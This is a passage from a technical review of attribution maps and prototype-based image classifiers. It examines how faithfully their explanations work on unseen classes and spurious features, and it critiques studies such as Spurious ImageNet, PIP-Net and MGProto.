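Blank areas probably account for some of the similarity. If a window is blank in both maps, every average and variance in the formula is zero, so the SSIM is exactly 1. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's attribution by the difference between the pixel and a baseline, which was black in this study. Fashion MNIST pictures have black backgrounds, so every network gives those background pixels an attribution of zero. If half the windows were blank in both maps, the rest would need an average SSIM of only 0.38 to produce the reported 0.69.

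The networks may also respond to the same edges. A digit network might label a pair of trousers "1" because of their long vertical sides, and a clothing network might label them "trousers" because of the same sides. Faithful maps would then look alike even though the networks gave different answers.

High similarity alone therefore does not show that a map is unfaithful. It would be useful to compare the first clothing network with a second one trained from a different random starting point. If their maps had an SSIM of 0.72, then the digit network's 0.70 would mean that the training data made almost no difference to how the maps looked. An SSIM of 0.95 between the two clothing networks would instead mean that the training data mattered a good deal.

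Guided Backpropagation is more suspect because it did badly in the original randomisation checks. The plain gradient passed them, so its similarity of 0.70 is weaker evidence against it. The advice about visual inspection holds either way, because a viewer cannot tell from a neat outline of a shirt whether the network was trained on shirts.

The study found a similar difficulty with mislabelled training pictures. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels in a set of bird and dog pictures, then compared maps for the affected pictures with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The SSIM ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across methods, so the maps would probably not help anyone find the wrong labels. The maps could still be faithful, because a network that has memorised one dog as a "bird" may recognise it by the same face and fur that the correctly trained network uses.

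### Networks trained on planted backgrounds

To train the network with telltale backgrounds mentioned earlier, the researchers cut birds and dogs out of photographs and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them.

The attribution maps were compared with two reference masks. The first gives full weight to the background and none to the animal. The second is the first mask multiplied by the attribution map for the same background without the animal.

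Scores against the weighted mask ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. Against the plain mask, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but VarGrad scored 0.075 and squared SmoothGrad 0.063. Random maps scored 0.000003. The researchers concluded from these scores that the methods identify the background.

VarGrad had the highest score on the mask that is mostly dark and almost the lowest on the mask that is bright across the whole background. This is likely because its maps are dark apart from a few bright spots, so they closely match the first mask but not the second.

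The weighted mask is also somewhat circular, because each method is scored against a reference it helps create. An edge detector would highlight the same bamboo stalks with or without a dog in front of them, so it could score well without using the network. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.82 on this mask, almost the same as the plain gradient's 0.83.

The plain mask avoids this but is only valid if the network ignores the animals. The 97% accuracy shows that the background is enough for the network to classify the images, but the network may also use the animals. Pasting birds onto bamboo and dogs onto sky would show whether the animal or the background has more influence.

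This kind of network would suit the earlier test of replacing the background behind a panda. It was trained on cut-out animals, so the pasted pictures would be less unfamiliar to it. If replacing the bamboo with sky changed the answer from "dog" to "bird", but replacing the panda with another unfamiliar animal left the answer as "dog", a faithful "dog" map for the original picture should highlight the bamboo.

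### What 54 people did with the maps

The user study used a ResNet-50 trained on ten dog breeds. Fifty-four people, recruited through a university mailing list, acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw pictures of dogs with the network's labels and attribution maps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

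The five conditions were a normal network, one with a randomised last layer, one trained on random labels, one trained with a fixed background for each breed, and the normal network applied to breeds it was not trained on. Each condition used attribution maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

The normal network's median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3, and the background-trained network's were 2, 2 and 3. With integrated gradients, the background-trained network's average rating was 3.05, slightly higher than the normal network's 2.81. Most participants noticed that the maps for the background-trained network did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the network anyway.

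Participants firmly rejected the networks with a randomised layer or random labels, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They also rejected the normal network on unseen breeds, again because of the predicted labels. For unseen breeds, the ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of map (p = 0.109).

That condition tests unseen classes directly, but it reveals little about the maps. Every label was wrong, and anyone who knew the breeds could see this without a map. The study also had no group that saw only the labels, so it can't show whether the maps had any effect. The researchers note that people might rely less on labels in tasks where they lack expertise. Microscope images would be a harder test, because most people couldn't tell that a label was wrong.

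### Spurious features that nobody suspects

Someone who already suspects that a classifier relies on the bamboo knows where to look on an attribution map. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations also help people without such a suspicion. They added one signal, either a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background, to a single class of the training data. The datasets were X-rays of hands and knees and pictures of ten dog breeds.

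Each network's reliance on the planted signal was tested by adding the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. A network was called "spurious" if this moved more than 85% of the pictures into the class with the planted signal, and "normal" if it moved fewer than 10% for every class and signal. This test is better evidence of reliance than accuracy on empty backgrounds, because it shows that the signal can override whatever else is in the picture.

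The table gives SSIM scores for the tag in hand X-rays. The reference mask highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and the mask, tagged X-rays | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map and the mask, tagged X-rays | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal networks' maps, tagged X-rays | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
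| Spurious and normal networks' maps, untagged X-rays | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also partly highlighted it when the network did not. For the plain gradient on dog pictures, the match with the mask was 0.71 for the spurious network and 0.76 for the normal one. Someone who saw the normal network's map could wrongly conclude that the network depended on the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

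The untagged X-rays simulate the situation of a user who has never seen the signal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no clear warning in this case, but the scores only partly support this conclusion. By their rule of thumb, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak visual similarity, so the two networks' maps looked different for three of the four methods. The conclusion may still be right in practice, because a user normally has only one network and no other maps to compare with its maps.

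A study of 200 participants using dog pictures gives more direct evidence. The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, rankings of influential training pictures, or scores from TCAV, which measures how sensitive a label is to a user-chosen concept. A control group saw only predictions.

Participants who had no warning gave a spurious network a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each kind of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations may have made people slightly more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Among those who knew about the signals, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV had an advantage because it directly tests a named concept, which someone has to choose first.

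Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed both the measurements and the broader conclusion. They found that heat maps of pure noise could have an SSIM similarity score of 0.996, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had estimated less than 0.001 for random images. The constants c₁ and c₂ in the formula may be one cause, because they dominate when a map's brightness varies very little and push the score towards 1. A rule of thumb for SSIM from one study may therefore not apply to another.

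Cardozo and colleagues used a trained classifier in place of the human viewer. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple synthetic pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each type, then had to tell from a single map which type a network was, for the other 30 of each type. With integrated gradients, it was 72% to 83% accurate on one dataset and 99% to 100% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. On the second dataset, it was at least 98% accurate even when the picture lacked the signal and came from a class that had never contained it.

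The maps therefore contained information that people would be unlikely to see. But the classifier had learned the signal from 70 networks with the same planted feature, and a hospital with one network and a tag it doesn't suspect has no such examples.

### Locating the unfamiliar part of a picture

A map for "bear" explains one label, but a user may want to know which part of a panda picture makes the network's answer unreliable. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image*, tried five ways of finding such regions. They define competence as the probability that the network's label is correct, and estimate a lower bound for it:

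competence ≥ P(label is correct, if the picture is familiar) × P(picture is familiar)

Suppose a network would be 90% likely to label a panda picture correctly if the picture were familiar, but there is only a 20% chance that it is. The competence score is the product of these, 0.18. The familiarity estimate depends on how far the picture's activations are from those of the training classes.

Four of the five methods use the competence score. *Cropping* scores small parts of the picture separately, and *masking* hides everything except one region. *Perturbation* alters one region and checks whether competence rises, while *gradients* measures how sensitive competence is to the pixels in each region. The fifth method, *reconstruction*, hides a region and uses a separate network to fill it in from the classifier's activations. A large reconstruction error marks the region as unfamiliar.

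In one test, Pohland and Tomlin trained a classifier on German speed limit signs of 30 km/h and above, then showed it signs for 20 km/h, a class it had not seen. They marked the digit 2 by hand as the unfamiliar region and treated the zero, the rest of the sign and the background as familiar. The table also includes LayerCAM and Eigen-CAM, two methods related to Grad-CAM that they tested for comparison.

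| Method | Pixels classified correctly (%) | Share of the 2 found (%) | Share of marked pixels on the 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 22.2 | 54.4 | 2.3 |
| Masking | 47.6 | 20.3 | 4.6 |
| Perturbation | 83.8 | 32.2 | 12.8 |
| Gradients | 84.0 | 61.0 | 12.8 |
| Reconstruction | 92.2 | 58.1 | 26.2 |
| LayerCAM | 87.6 | 54.0 | 14.1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 71.7 | 62.2 | 6.8 |

Reconstruction did best overall, classifying 92.2% of the pixels correctly. But the rates in the study imply that the 2 covered only about 3.5% of the pixels, so a map that marked nothing would have classified about 96.5% correctly. The last column is more informative. It shows that only about a quarter of the pixels that reconstruction marked belonged to the 2.

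Pohland and Tomlin conclude that ordinary attribution maps are unsuitable for this task. Their other datasets support this more clearly than the signs do. In simulated pictures of the moon, reconstruction found 89% of the pixels showing unfamiliar astronauts and structures, while the best ordinary map found 39%. On the signs, LayerCAM, an ordinary method, classified more pixels correctly than four of the five new methods.

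The hand-drawn reference marks what a person knows to be new, which may not be what lowered the competence score. A 2 looks much like a 3, which the classifier was trained on, and the researchers suggest that parts of the background may have resembled the training data less than the 2 did. The gradients method often gave more weight to the zero than to the 2. This is an error when judged against the reference, but it could correctly show what lowered the score.

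Reconstruction has the opposite problem. It doesn't use the competence score, so it may find something new in the picture without showing why the score was low. Pohland and Tomlin suggest combining reconstruction with gradients. In pictures of a park with an unfamiliar pavilion, the combination classified 80% of pixels correctly, against 77% for gradients alone and 76% for reconstruction alone.

Cropping and masking may have done badly because they themselves create unfamiliar images. A small square cut from a road sign could get a low competence score whatever it contains, which would make familiar regions look responsible for a failure. The same problem affects deletion tests.

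The reference region would be harder to draw for a panda than for a road sign. A panda's eye patches are new to a network trained on bears, zebras and birds, but its fur and legs are not, and the combination may be the unusual part. Whoever draws the region would have to decide whether to include the whole animal.

### Checking whether a network suits a set of X-rays

Two studies from 2025 used attribution maps on unfamiliar images for different purposes. In *Gradient Attention Map Based Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (April 2025), Halimi Milani, Nikho and colleagues tried to detect when a medical network is applied to the wrong kind of image. The images were scans of a joint at the base of the skull, which doctors sort into five stages of fusion. The mismatched networks had learned to predict whether patients with a particular jaw misalignment needed surgery, so the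 five fusion stages were unseen classes for them.

The team computed Grad-CAM maps for the scans and used seven measures, including SSIM and the overlap between highlighted areas, to compare them with the average map of a reference network trained on such scans. From these measures, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, classified the network as suitable or unsuitable. It was right for 87.5% of 586 samples, compared with 53% for always answering "unsuitable".

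The average SSIM with the reference was 0.38 for suitable networks and 0.20 for unsuitable ones, so the training data made a visible difference to the maps here, unlike in the clothing experiment. But the ranges overlapped heavily (0.09 to 0.70 for suitable networks and 0.02 to 0.70 for unsuitable ones), so anyone judging a network's suitability by SSIM alone would often be wrong.

The random forest's accuracy rose to 99.4% when Halimi Milani and colleagues replaced the maps with activations from the network's first layer. These activations mostly reflect simple patterns such as edges, so the random forest may have detected differences in the networks' early filters rather than whether the networks used the right anatomy. The cross-validation also appears to divide the samples rather than the networks, in which case the random forest could partly have learned to recognise individual networks.

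The method needs a trusted reference network and images that always show the anatomy in roughly the same place. An average map would be of little use for photographs of pandas, which can appear anywhere in the frame. Because the method measures agreement with the reference, a suitable network that used different but valid evidence could fail.

The team separately added a sixth label for irrelevant X-rays, and the network identified every one of them in testing. But it had trained on irrelevant X-rays of the same type, so they were no longer an unseen class. The result doesn't show whether the network would apply the label to other kinds of irrelevant image.

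### Selecting regions when the network is uncertain

*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, December 2025) tests methods that explain a prediction by selecting a small set of image regions. These methods add one region at a time, choosing the one that most improves a combined score. In SMDL, an existing method, one term in this score is the network's confidence. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan replace that term with an estimate of uncertainty. To compute it, they add random noise to the network's weights, measure how strongly its output responds to changes in each layer's activations, and compare the pattern with that of the training data.

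A network for classifying 200 bird species was tested on four sets of pictures. The unseen classes were 50 CIFAR-100 categories that contain no animals. The table shows the results for one way of dividing the pictures into regions.

| Test pictures | Insertion, SMDL | Insertion, new method | Deletion, SMDL | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds from the training dataset's collection | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
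| Birds from another collection | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Altered bird pictures | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Non-animal objects | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The new method improved insertion on all four sets, including by 12% for unseen classes. The comparison is reasonably fair because both methods explain the same network on the same pictures, although the tables give no margins of error.

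Gupta and colleagues also take the drop in insertion score from 0.725 to 0.311 as evidence that explanations are much worse on unfamiliar pictures. The network's lower confidence on those pictures could produce the same drop. For example, a network might give its chosen label a probability of 90% for a familiar bird and 40% for a pepper. Even if perfect explanations restored those probabilities almost immediately, the insertion scores would be about 0.9 and 0.4.

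The deletion scores fit this account. They were slightly better for non-animal objects than for familiar birds, which would be strange if the attribution maps had become much worse. Lower confidence would reduce both insertion and deletion scores, making insertion look worse and deletion look better. Dividing each score by the soft label for the complete picture would help separate the effect of lower confidence from that of worse maps.

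The team's examples also rely partly on plausibility. They prefer their method for a sweet pepper because it selects the pepper rather than scattered background regions. But the network had to label the pepper as a bird species, and it may have used the background to do so. In that case, the scattered regions would be the more faithful explanation.

A second experiment tested explanations of the outputs of GroundingDINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions. Insertion scores improved in all eight comparisons, but deletion scores worsened in seven. One dataset, made up of pictures of plant and animal species, was meant to represent unseen classes. It is a weaker test than the non-animal objects because, as with CLIP, the classes may not have been new to the model.

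## Self-explaining classifiers shown unseen classes

Whereas attribution methods explain an ordinary classifier's answer afterward, a prototype classifier produces its explanation while computing the answer. It compares parts of the picture with its learned prototypes, such as a bear's ear or a zebra's flank, and adds up the similarities for each label.

### How similarities become evidence

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an early design of this kind, known as ProtoPNet. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into a coarse grid, with a list of activations for each cell. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The classifier finds the cell closest to each prototype and converts the distance, d, into a similarity. Hase, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes*,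 use the formula

similarity = ln[1 + 1 ÷ (d² + ε)]

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. The table uses invented distances for a panda and a network with two prototypes per label.

| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest part of the panda | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bear's ear | 0.1 | 2.40 |
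| Bear's muzzle | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Zebra's flank | 0.3 | 1.47 |
| Zebra's hoof | 4 | 0.22 |
| Bird's wing | 4 | 0.22 |
| Bird's beak | 4 | 0.22 |

If every prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the raw scores are 3.50 for bear, 1.69 for zebra and 0.45 for bird. Softmax turns the bear score into 83%. A researcher can see that the ear contributed most to "bear" and the flank most to "zebra".

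From time to time during training, the software replaces each prototype with the activations of the most similar patch from a training picture of the same class, so an explanation can show the prototype as part of a real photograph.

The explanation uses the same similarities and weights as the classification, so it can't attribute the score to a prototype that didn't contribute to it. But it can still be unfaithful in other ways. A ProtoPNet for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes, and people usually see only the ten strongest matches. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, tested whether ten were enough by deleting the rest. In ProtoPool, a later design that shares prototypes between classes, only 12% of the answers stayed the same.

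The heat map that marks the matching part can also mislead. The software makes it by enlarging the coarse grid. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) points out that each grid cell depends on a much larger area of the picture than the map suggests.

The explanation also does not show why two lists of activations are close. The panda's ear may match the bear's because both are round, both are dark, or both have grass behind them. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with cartoons of children who are happy when the picture contains a sun or a dog. A classifier could learn a single prototype that responds to both. Someone who saw only the sun as the prototype's example would misread every match with a dog, even though the arithmetic was correct.

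### Placing an unseen object in a broad category

Hase and colleagues arranged their classes in a hierarchy, so that a network could recognise a forklift as a vehicle without a label for forklifts. They trained their model, HPnet, on 15 ImageNet classes and held out 15 others from the same broad categories. Among the vehicles, they trained it on ambulances, pickups and sports cars and held out cabs, forklifts, tractors and mountain bikes.

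HPnet has a separate set of prototypes for each branching point in its class hierarchy. One set distinguishes vehicles from animals, weapons and other broad categories, and another distinguishes ambulances from pickups and sports cars. To find the probability of "ambulance", the network multiplies the probability of "vehicle" by the probability of "ambulance" among vehicles. One vehicle prototype responded to the wheels of both pickups and sports cars, a general feature that could help the network recognize a forklift as a vehicle.

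The team trained its networks from scratch because a network already trained on all of ImageNet would have learned from labelled forklifts. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of five networks of each kind.

| Network | Exact class, familiar objects | Broad category, familiar objects | Broad category, held-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (VGG-16) | 82.2 | 92.8 | 62.3 |
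| Prototypes without a hierarchy | 81.6 | 92.6 | 60.2 |
| HPnet | 82.6 | 93.6 | 62.2 |

Guessing would place about 17% of the held-out objects in the right broad category. HPnet did much better, but so did the ordinary network, which has no hierarchy. Hase and colleagues scored the ordinary network by adding up the probabilities it gave to the classes within each broad category. In the panda example, 60% for bear and 39% for zebra add up to 99% for "mammal". The hierarchy gave HPnet explanations for its broad answers but did not make those answers more accurate.

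An unseen class now has a correct answer at one level but not at the level below. Researchers can therefore measure accuracy on unseen classes and compare the explanations for right and wrong answers. For example, HPnet correctly labelled a forklift as a vehicle, and the strongest evidence was a match between its wheel and a wheel prototype. HPnet also labelled a revolver an "everyday object" with a probability of 99.2%. The four strongest prototypes contributed 3.04, 2.38, 1.47 and 0.14 to that score, so a developer could start by checking what the first three respond to.

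These were individual cases. Overall, the network in the forklift example classified 61% of forklifts as vehicles, and the one in the revolver example classified 53% of revolvers as weapons. A network can also get the broad category right by relying on a spurious feature, such as the tarmac under a forklift. Because the categories are based on meaning rather than appearance, a network with good visual features might still fail to group a mountain bike with an ambulance.

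Hase and colleagues separately tested whether a detector could tell new kinds of vehicle from familiar ones, and did the same for the other categories. They trained the detector on some of the held-out classes and tested it on another, with equal numbers of familiar and new objects, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right 73.7% of the time. It was a logistic regression, a simple formula that combines the network's raw scores. The prototypes could therefore explain why HPnet classified the forklift as a vehicle, but not directly why the detector classified it as new.

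### Finding no evidence for any label

PIP-Net can abstain when an image contains no relevant prototype, because every class then scores near zero. For each cell in its grid, it estimates the probability that the cell shows each prototype. A prototype's presence score is its highest probability in any cell, and a class's score is the sum of the presence scores, each multiplied by the class's weight for that prototype. PIP-Net applies softmax to the class scores only during training, so afterwards they can all stay near zero.

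Probabilities must still sum to one across the prototypes within each cell. A cell showing a panda's eye patch therefore adds no evidence only if its probability goes to prototypes that count towards no class, or is spread thinly over many. This is usually possible because many prototypes count towards no class. A version trained on 37 breeds of cat and dog started with up to 768 prototypes but used only about 172 of them for its labels.

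PIP-Net's weights can't be negative, so nothing in a picture can count against a class. If a panda's ear closely matches a bear prototype, "bear" gets some evidence even if the rest of the animal looks nothing like a bear.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, take a different approach. Their model, MGProto, treats each prototype as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of activations. The fit between a picture and a class is

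fit = w₁ × exp(−πd₁²) + w₂ × exp(−πd₂²) + …

where d₁ is the distance from the first prototype to the closest part of the picture, and the weights for each class sum to one. MGProto abstains if the total fit over all classes is too low. With equal weights and the distances in the table above, the panda's fit is 0.47 for bear, 0.19 for zebra and almost zero for bird, a total of 0.66. A microscope slide with a squared distance of 4 from every prototype would have a total of about 0.00001. ProtoPNet's softmax would hide this poor fit and give the slide equal shares of the three labels.

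Both teams tested detection with datasets of birds, cars and pets. They trained a network on one dataset, set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures from that dataset, and measured how many pictures from another dataset the network wrongly accepted. The MGProto figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper.

| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Accepted by PIP-Net (%) | Accepted by MGProto (%) |
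|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Birds | Pets | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Pets | Birds | 12.9 | 8.0 |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9 | 0.08 |

A car is very different from a bird, so these low rates may not hold for classes that resemble the training classes. In a harder test, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2022) trained a ProtoPNet on 150 bird species and used the distance to the nearest prototype to detect images of 50 other species. The AUROC was 69.1%, compared with 95.8% for pictures of house numbers.

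Pretraining also complicates the results, because the networks may already have learned from labelled pictures of the "unfamiliar" classes, even though those classes had no prototypes. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues started with a network trained on ImageNet, which has labels for many birds. Wang, Chen and colleagues started with networks trained on ImageNet or iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs.

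### Detecting an unfamiliar picture and explaining it

A detector can correctly reject a panda for the wrong reason, such as an unusual fence behind it, so good detection doesn't show that the accompanying explanation is right. Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared MGProto with specialised detectors on CIFAR-10. MGProto wrongly accepted 23.8% of unfamiliar pictures on average, while NCA, a detector that uses no learned prototypes, accepted 21.5%, so good detection evidently doesn't require prototypes that people can inspect.

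*ProtoGCD* (April 2025) separates the two tasks even more clearly. It trains a prototype-based model on labelled old classes and unlabelled new ones, then proposes using existing scores, such as the highest soft label, to reject pictures from any further class. These scores don't depend on how the model learned its prototypes, so a high rejection rate would be little evidence that the prototypes make sense.

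An explanation can also be useful when detection fails. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) presents PCX, which explains ordinary networks rather than self-explaining ones but uses a related idea. PCX measures how much each neuron in a late layer contributes to a prediction and treats each neuron as a concept, such as "red colour" or "water". It then learns the typical patterns of contributions for each class and flags predictions that depart from them. For a flamingo standing in a lot of water, it might show that the network relied more on water and less on red than usual.

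On a network trained to recognise birds, PCX detected unfamiliar pictures with an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 98.0%, compared with 92.0% for the highest soft label. On networks trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, an existing detector based on the raw scores did slightly better than PCX. PCX was worse at separating similar classes, such as different kinds of cat, with an AUC of 71% to 83% depending on the network, even though the networks were trained on all of these classes.

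In one failure, PCX accepted an unfamiliar, blurry picture that the network had labelled "Windsor tie". Its explanation showed that a "blur" concept was highly relevant both to this picture and to typical tie pictures. Dreyer and colleagues traced this to the many low-resolution tie pictures in the training data. Their account is convincing, but it would be stronger with a causal test, such as sharpening the picture and checking whether the tie score falls.

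The table compares what each team measured. All of the explanation tests in the last column used familiar classes.

| Method | Detection of unfamiliar pictures | How the team tested explanations |
|---|---|---|
| HPnet | 73.7% correct on new kinds of known broad categories | Whether the patches closest to a prototype come from its own class |
| PIP-Net | 0.9% to 12.9% wrongly accepted | Whether each prototype matches a single part of a bird |
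| ProtoPNet | AUROC of 69.1% for new bird species | Whether people find the prototypes useful |
| MGProto | 0.05% to 8.0% wrongly accepted | Whether prototypes match consistent parts, and whether deleting those parts changes the answer |
| PCX | Average AUC of 98.0% for a bird network | Whether removing the most relevant concepts lowers the score |

These studies offer only examples for unseen classes, such as the forklift, the revolver and the blurry picture. Nauta and colleagues, for instance, reported purity for test pictures of known birds but not for unseen classes, where a "bird's wing" prototype might match a car door. Purity is the share of a prototype's ten closest patches that show the same body part. On the known birds, it averaged 0.93 for PIP-Net's best version and 0.46 for the original ProtoPNet.

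Researchers could fill this gap by computing existing measures separately for familiar and held-out classes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) provides software for 22 such measures, 13 of them new, and applies them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net.

### Whether matched parts look alike to people

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues proposed four requirements for useful prototypes. Each should show something a person can recognise, and different prototypes should show different things. A prototype should still match when its subject changes size, position or angle, and it should be relevant to the task.

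Five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the western grebe, a water bird, showed the neck. When researchers cropped a picture to the bird's head, two of the three closest prototypes belonged to other species. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) also found that ProtoPNet often compares mostly the same part of an object. For a bird of a species it was not trained on, such a network might base both its answer and its explanation on the neck alone.

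In one study, 15 people guessed which of ten everyday classes ProtoPNet's prototypes came from, and were right 98% of the time. But only 27% of the prototypes seemed useful to all 15. Recognising a prototype's class is also easier than judging whether part of a new picture resembles the prototype.

Davoodi and colleagues tested that resemblance directly with online participants. They trained six kinds of prototype classifier on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. Participants judged whether each prototype showed a relevant part of the object, and whether it looked like the part the network had matched with it. In a third task, they saw the ten strongest matches for a picture and tried to predict the network's answer.

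| Classifier | Prototype acceptable by itself (%) | Matched parts look alike (%) | Answer predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Even for the best classifier, participants thought that fewer than half of the matched parts looked alike, yet they could predict most of the networks' answers. Each match came with a confidence value and a number for its class, so participants could pick the class number with the most and strongest matches without seeing any resemblance. They could follow how the network added up the evidence, but often not why a match counted as evidence.

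The prediction scores may also be somewhat too high, because the team used only pictures whose ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's answer. The similarity scores are harder to interpret because the study had no randomly paired parts for comparison. If people had said 30% of random pairs looked alike, a score of 43% would be very poor.

A match that looks wrong to people can still be faithful, since the network did use it. Davoodi and colleagues explain that a prototype classifier only needs a picture to be closer to the correct class's prototypes than to the others, even if it isn't similar to them. With a single prototype for each of the seven animal groups, TesNet was about 88% accurate even though the matched parts looked very little alike.

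The problem could be worse for a panda, because the closest prototype may be far away and still determine the answer. The study used only familiar classes and didn't include PIP-Net, so it doesn't measure how much worse. Researchers could repeat the similarity task with pictures from familiar and held-out species, mixed with random pairs. If people judged matches for held-out species to be alike no more often than random pairs, they would have little reason to trust those explanations, however well the network detected that the species was new.

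## What images outside the label set reveal about the training data

ImageNet's usual 1,000 labels include "hummingbird" but not "bird feeder", so bird feeders are an unseen class for a network trained on those labels. If such a network confidently labels a photograph of an empty feeder "hummingbird", something in the photograph other than a hummingbird must be enough to produce the label. A researcher can then look through the training pictures for an explanation, such as many hummingbirds drinking from feeders.

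This reasoning doesn't use an attribution map or a prototype, so it doesn't depend on an explanation method being faithful. But it shows only that the whole photograph is enough to produce the label. The feeder alone may not be enough, because the photograph may also contain red flowers or a blurred green garden. The feeder may not be necessary either, since the network could recognise hummingbirds without one. And because softmax always gives some label the highest probability, the prediction means little unless that probability is high.

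### Photographs that show the feature without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for features that can trigger a label by themselves, which they call "harmful" spurious features. They first looked for distinct groups within each class's training pictures, such as hummingbirds at feeders.

They used the activations just before the last layer of a ResNet-50. For each picture, they listed the products of activation and weight that go into the class's raw score, and subtracted the average list for the class. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which these lists vary most from picture to picture. Each direction v contributes

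α = (v₁ + v₂ + …) × (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + …)

to the raw score, where d₁, d₂ and so on are one picture's differences from the class average.

Suppose there are only two activations, and their products for a certain picture are 3 and 1 above average. The entries of the direction (0.8, 0.6) add up to 1.4, and its dot product with (3, 1) is 3, so α is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2. For the direction (0.6, −0.8), the sum is −0.2 and the dot product is 1, so α is −0.2. The two α values add up to 4, which is how far the picture's raw score is above the class average. If (0.8, 0.6) corresponds to feeders, the feeder has added 4.2 to the score.

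For each class, the team took the 128 directions with the most variation. They generated an image for each by starting from plain grey and adjusting the pixels to raise α, then kept the ten directions whose images got the highest probability for the class. They used a network that resists adversarial attacks, because this procedure produces meaningless noise with an ordinary network.

A person then looked at each generated image, the five training pictures with the highest α, and their Grad-CAM maps. The person marked a direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the training pictures all contained that thing, and the maps mostly highlighted areas away from the object. Screening every class took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained across 233 classes.

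To test whether these features were enough by themselves, the team sorted the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α. For each of 100 features, they selected 75 photographs in which two people agreed that the feature was present and the class object was not. They call the resulting dataset Spurious ImageNet.

The team also required at least two of four networks to give each photograph the class's label, so the dataset can't show how often a feature causes mistakes in general. On these photographs, which were not chosen at random, ConvNeXt-L, a strong network, labelled 71% of the handwriting images "quill" (a caption in the paper gives 76%), and the paper reports 100% for "puck" on images of ice hockey.

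Neuhaus and colleagues also ran a small check that avoids this problem. They collected ten photographs for each of three classes without using any network to choose them. They then tested the ResNet-50 they had used to find the features, with and without a correction called SpuFix, which subtracts α from the raw score whenever a spurious direction has raised that score.

| Label | What the photographs show | Photographs given the label | Average probability | Given the label after SpuFix | Average probability after SpuFix |
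|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird | Bird feeders | 6 of 10 | 57% | 3 of 10 | 13% |
| Gondola | Canals and buildings | 8 of 10 | 61% | 4 of 10 | 13% |
| Flagpole | US flags | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 of 10 | 5% |

The network gave 21 of the 30 photographs the wrong label. Thirty is a small sample, and because this network is only 57.4% accurate on ImageNet, a more accurate one might make fewer of these mistakes.

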